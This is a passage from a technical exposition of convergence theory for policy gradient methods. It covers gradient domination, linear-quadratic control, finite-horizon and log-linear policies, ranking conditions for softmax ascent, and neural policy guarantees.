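Every stationary point of the full objective is then optimal. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of $V$ at $\theta$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the gradient of $B_{\pi_\theta}$ with respect to the parameters of $\pi'$, evaluated at $\pi'=\pi_\theta$. If the gradient of $V$ vanishes, the current policy is stationary for the one-step problem and, because that problem is well behaved, solves it within the class. By closure, the current policy is also as good as the greedy policy on the one-step problem, so no covered state has an action with a positive advantage and the policy is optimal.

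In the two-state example, $B_\pi$ is linear in the new probability, so only closure can fail. At $\theta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$, staying is worth more than crossing in both states (5 against 4.05 on the left, 5.05 against 4.5 on the right). The greedy policy therefore stays in both states, which no single $\theta$ can represent. Unrestricted policy iteration would adopt this policy and then, at the next update, send the agent right from both states.

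The class of all tabular policies is trivially closed, and $B_\pi$ is linear under the direct parametrisation, which recovers the earlier result that stationary policies are optimal. The class of softmax policies with finite logits is not closed, because a greedy policy usually needs infinite logits. A class can be closed without including every policy. In some stopping problems, for example, the best rule is to stop when the state crosses a threshold, and the class of threshold policies is closed. This class is not convex, because an even mixture of two threshold policies is not a threshold policy.

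If the one-step problem satisfies gradient domination, the full objective does too, with a constant that worsens as the horizon grows or coverage gets poorer. If $B_\pi$ is concave in the parameters, the gap is at most proportional to a first-order gain like the earlier $G$, and smoothness gives a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. If $B_\pi$ is strongly concave, the gap is at most proportional to the squared gradient, and convergence is exponential. Bhandari and Russo also bound the loss at a stationary point when the policy class is only approximately closed.

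### Linear-quadratic control

Linear-quadratic control is a standard model for steering a physical system. States and actions are vectors, and

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=s_t^\top Cs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t,$$

where $C$ and $R$ are positive definite matrices. The reward is minus the cost. Some linear policy $a=\theta s$ is optimal, so the search can be limited to matrices $\theta$.

The objective is still not concave. Suppose the action sets the next state, so $s_{t+1}=a_t$, and the state has two coordinates $(x,y)$. One policy chooses $(3y,0)$ and another chooses $(0,3x)$. Each brings the state to zero within two steps. Their average chooses $(1.5y,1.5x)$, so the state grows by half at every step. At $\gamma=0.9$ the average policy has infinite discounted cost, although both original policies have finite cost.

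Both of Bhandari and Russo's conditions hold here. The discounted cost of a stable linear policy, meaning one with finite cost from every state, has the form $J_\theta(s)=s^\top K_\theta s$. The one-step problem is therefore to minimise

$$a^\top Ra+s^\top Cs+\gamma(As+Ba)^\top K_\theta(As+Ba),$$

which is a convex quadratic function of $a$. Setting its derivative in $a$ to zero gives $H_\theta a=-\gamma B^\top K_\theta As$, where $H_\theta=R+\gamma B^\top K_\theta B$. The solution is linear in $s$, so it can be written $a=\bar\theta s$ for some matrix $\bar\theta$. Improving a linear policy thus gives another linear policy, and the one-step cost is also a convex quadratic in the new policy's matrix.

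Maryam Fazel and colleagues had already proved gradient domination for this problem in 2018 by direct calculation. Let $\Sigma_0=\mathbb E[s_0s_0^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the starting states, and let $\Sigma_\star$ be the discounted sum of these matrices along the optimal policy's trajectories. With $\lambda_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue, the discounted version of the inequality is

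$$J_\theta-J^\star\ \le\ \frac{\|\Sigma_\star\|}{4\,\lambda_{\min}(R)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_0)^2}\;\|\nabla J_\theta\|^2 .$$

The proof parallels the tabular one. The performance difference lemma bounds the gap by the one-step improvements available along the optimal trajectory. Each improvement is quadratic in $E=H_\theta(\theta-\bar\theta)$, and the gradient is $2E\Sigma_\theta$, where $\Sigma_\theta$ is the counterpart of $\Sigma_\star$ for the current policy. Since $\Sigma_\theta$ is at least $\Sigma_0$, a small gradient implies that $E$ is small.

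Unlike the softmax constant, this constant does not depend on the current policy. Exact gradient descent on the cost converges exponentially without the regulariser that the earlier exponential rate for continuous states and actions required.

The guarantee requires a stable starting policy, since an unstable one has infinite cost and no usable gradient. No single smoothness constant holds for all stable policies, because the cost and its curvature grow without limit near the edge of the stable region. But the curvature is bounded among policies whose cost is at most that of the starting policy, and a sufficiently short gradient step lowers the cost and so stays within this set. Stability also rules out the fractal landscapes described earlier. Those can arise only when nearby trajectories separate in the long run by a factor of at least $\gamma^{-1}$ per step, and under a stable policy the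 factor is below $\gamma^{-1/2}$.

### Finite horizons

Closure is unnecessary if the problem lasts a fixed number of periods and each period has its own parameters. Bhandari and Russo prove by backward induction that every stationary point is then optimal if the class contains an optimal policy and the one-step problems under the optimal future values are well behaved. The proof also requires that episodes can start in later periods. Giving the left-right example a finite horizon and a separate $\theta$ for each period does not meet these requirements, because the best action in the last period is to stay, which means left in one state and right in the other.

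This result describes stationary points but gives no rate. Chen, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Landscape of Policy Optimization for Finite Horizon MDPs*, derive a form of gradient domination from three conditions. The gradients must be bounded. In each period, the one-step problem under the optimal future values must satisfy gradient domination. Finally, replacing the current policy in later periods with the optimal one must change an earlier period's gradient by at most a multiple of the later periods' shortfalls.

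The earlier process that needs two right choices illustrates the last condition. If a share $m$ of episodes start in the second state, the derivative for the first choice is $(1-m)\gamma q$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing correctly in the second state. If the second choice were optimal, the derivative would be $(1-m)\gamma$. The difference, $(1-m)\gamma(1-q)$, is proportional to the second choice's shortfall $1-q$, so the gradient for the first choice becomes reliable as $q$ approaches 1.

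Under these conditions, policy gradient methods converge exponentially with exact gradients and need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, with sampled gradients. Both bounds grow only polynomially with the number of periods. The sample count is smaller than the earlier $\varepsilon^{-2}$ lower bound because that bound covers problems where the gap is proportional to the gradient's length rather than its square. The applications include finite-horizon linear-quadratic control and an inventory problem in which the policy orders enough stock to reach a set level. For the inventory problem with demand that depends on a changing market state, this was the first sample bound.

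### Log-linear policies and approximation error

A log-linear policy gives each action the logit $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a fixed feature vector. It has one parameter per feature, regardless of the number of states.

The least-squares fit that gives the natural policy gradient its direction usually cannot match the advantages exactly, and the effect of the error depends on where it lies. The gap depends on advantages where the optimal policy goes, while the regression minimises squared error over the training data. Suppose that the mean squared error in the data is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$, and that the optimal policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data does. Then

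$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \text{optimisation error}+\frac{\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2019, with an optimisation error of order $1/\sqrt T$ for the best of $T$ policies. Later work made the optimisation error exponentially small by letting the step size grow. The second term does not shrink with training. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=25$ and typical errors of 0.1 in the advantages, this term is 5, which is half the largest value a policy can have.

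The second term disappears only if the features represent the advantages exactly. In their language-model setting, Huang and colleagues prove that an exact mirror descent step stays inside the log-linear class if and only if the reward is linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. This serves as the closure condition for log-linear policies.

### Why the ranking of actions matters more

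A large error does not mean the algorithm fails. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) compares three one-state problems, each with four actions whose rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two features, and the problems differ only in which action has which features.

| Features of the four actions | Fitting error | Fitted rewards | Natural gradient reaches | Softmax ascent reaches |
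|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,-2),(-1,0),(0,1),(2,0)$ | 14.23 | $4.4,\,-0.8,\,-2.2,\,1.6$ | 9 | 9 |
| $(0,-2),(0,1),(-1,0),(2,0)$ | 14.32 | $4,\,-2,\,-1,\,2$ | 9 | 8 |
| $(-1,0),(0,-2),(0,1),(2,0)$ | 14.56 | $-0.6,\,3.6,\,-1.8,\,1.2$ | 8 | 9 |

The fitting errors are almost equal and larger than the whole range of rewards, so the bound above is useless for all three problems. Yet the natural gradient fails only on the third problem, and softmax ascent fails only on the second.

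In this version of the natural gradient, the regression weights all actions equally, so the fitted rewards $\hat r$ never change and every update adds $\eta\hat r$ to the logits. The ratio of the best action's probability to that of action $a$ is therefore multiplied by $\exp\big(\eta(\hat r(a^*)-\hat r(a))\big)$ at each update. The algorithm converges to the best action from every starting point if and only if that action has the strictly highest fitted reward, and it then converges exponentially. The general natural gradient weights actions by how often the current policy chooses them, so its fit changes during training and this theorem does not cover it.

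The outcome of softmax ascent depends on how the actions share parameters. In the middle problem, the logits of the best and second-best actions are $-2\theta_2$ and $\theta_2$, so raising the second-best action's logit by 1 lowers the best action's by 2. Once the policy almost always chooses the second-best action, most of the remaining probability belongs to the two worst actions. Gradient ascent raises $\theta_2$ to make them less likely, which lowers the best action's logit further. In the first problem, the best and third-best actions have logits $-2\theta_2$ and $\theta_2$. When the policy favours the second-best action, the best action's high reward and the third-best action's low reward both push $\theta_2$ down, and the policy eventually shifts to the best action.

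Softmax ascent can fail even when the features fit the rewards exactly. Mei and colleagues give a problem with three actions whose rewards, 4, 2 and $-2$, are linear in two features. From one starting point, softmax ascent never converges to the best action. This result settled a question that the 2019 work had left open.

They proposed instead that softmax ascent succeeds if some linear function of the features, with coefficients $w$, ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards, and no action's feature vector has a larger inner product with another action's vector than with itself. The derivative of the expected reward in the direction $w$ is the covariance, under the policy, of this linear function and the reward. Because the two rank the actions identically, the covariance is positive for every policy that is not deterministic. Softmax policies with finite parameters are never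 deterministic, so gradient ascent has no stationary point at finite parameters and can fail only by approaching a suboptimal deterministic policy.

The condition on inner products does not rule out that drift. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* reports a counterexample that Mei and colleagues themselves constructed, and replaces the condition with a stronger one. For all actions $i$, $j$ and $k$ such that $i$ has a higher reward than both $j$ and $k$, it requires

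$$\big\langle\phi_i-\phi_j,\ \phi_{a^*}-\phi_k\big\rangle\ \ge\ 0,$$

with strict inequality if $i=a^*$ or $j=k$. Raising the logit of $i$ relative to $j$ moves the parameters along $\phi_i-\phi_j$. The condition ensures that this never lowers the best action relative to $k$. In the middle problem of the table, the inner product for $i=2$ and $j=k=3$ is $-1$.

Together with distinct rewards and the ranking condition, this guarantees convergence to the best action from every starting point, given exact gradients and a small enough step. With sampled rewards, the result holds for any constant step size and doesn't need the ranking condition. The $1/T$ rate for small steps again has a constant that depends on how improbable the best action becomes during the run. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Softmax ascent reached the best action on the last problem in the table, which violates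 the inner-product condition because the value for $i=1$, $j=2$ and $k=3$ is $-1$.

### The unsolved case of many states

Nobody has yet extended these ranking conditions to processes with many states. In such processes, $Q^\pi(s,\cdot)$ takes the place of the rewards, and its ranking of the actions can change as the policy improves. In the earlier process where leaving the first state gives a reward of 0.6, $Q^\pi$ is higher for leaving than for going on when $\pi$ is uniform, but lower when $\pi$ is optimal.

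Mei and colleagues sketch a partial argument that softmax ascent converges from a good starting policy. They assume that one linear function of the features ranks the actions in every state as the optimal Q function does, and that the current policy is good enough for its own Q values to give the same ranking. Each update then moves the parameters further in the right direction, which suggests convergence. The argument doesn't cover an arbitrary start, where the Q values may rank the actions wrongly and shared features may spread the error from one state to another.

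### Neural policies

Existing guarantees for neural networks avoid the general problem, for example by assuming an extremely wide network whose weights barely move during training. The network's output is then almost linear in the weights, as though it had a fixed set of features. Lingxiao Wang and colleagues analysed two-layer policies of this kind in 2019, as Bhandari and Russo note. Their analysis does not cover networks that learn substantially new features, although learning features is a main reason for using deep networks.

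Mean-field analyses also let the width go to infinity, but they scale the network so that individual neurons can move far from their initial weights. They describe training as the evolution of a probability distribution over neuron weights. These results usually add entropy regularisation and describe the infinite-width limit, so they do not directly bound the error of a network of practical size.

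Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, allow any parametrised function $f_\theta(s,a)$, including a deep network. In the version based on KL divergence, each update fits the new function by regression to

$$Q^{(t)}(s,a)+\frac{\eta_{t-1}}{\eta_t}f^{(t)}(s,a)$$

and sets the policy proportional to $\exp(\eta_tf^{(t+1)})$. With a perfect fit this is exactly the natural policy gradient.

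The usual proof relies on the inequality behind mirror descent, which requires each update to maximise over a convex set, and a class of neural policies is generally not convex. This construction avoids the problem because each update ends by projecting, in every state, onto the full set of action distributions, which is convex. The network's limitations affect the analysis only through regression errors.

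With geometrically growing step sizes, the method converges exponentially when the action set is finite, even if the state space is infinite, up to an error that depends on how good the fit is. For shallow networks, Alfano and colleagues bound the number of samples needed by order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, up to logarithmic factors. For deep networks, the theorem assumes a given accuracy for each regression and does not show that training achieves it. The theorem also does not cover ordinary policy gradient, which updates the network's weights without solving a regression each time.

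Continuous actions add a further obstacle. With finitely many actions, the expected Q value is linear in the action probabilities, so a mirror descent update is a concave problem in every state. *Policy Optimization over General State and Action Spaces* (2022) proves a global guarantee for mirror descent with approximate Q functions when the action set is finite. When the policy chooses a point in a continuous set, the update must maximise the approximate Q function, which may have several peaks. The analysis then depends on how sharply that function curves, which is generally unknown when the algorithm runs.
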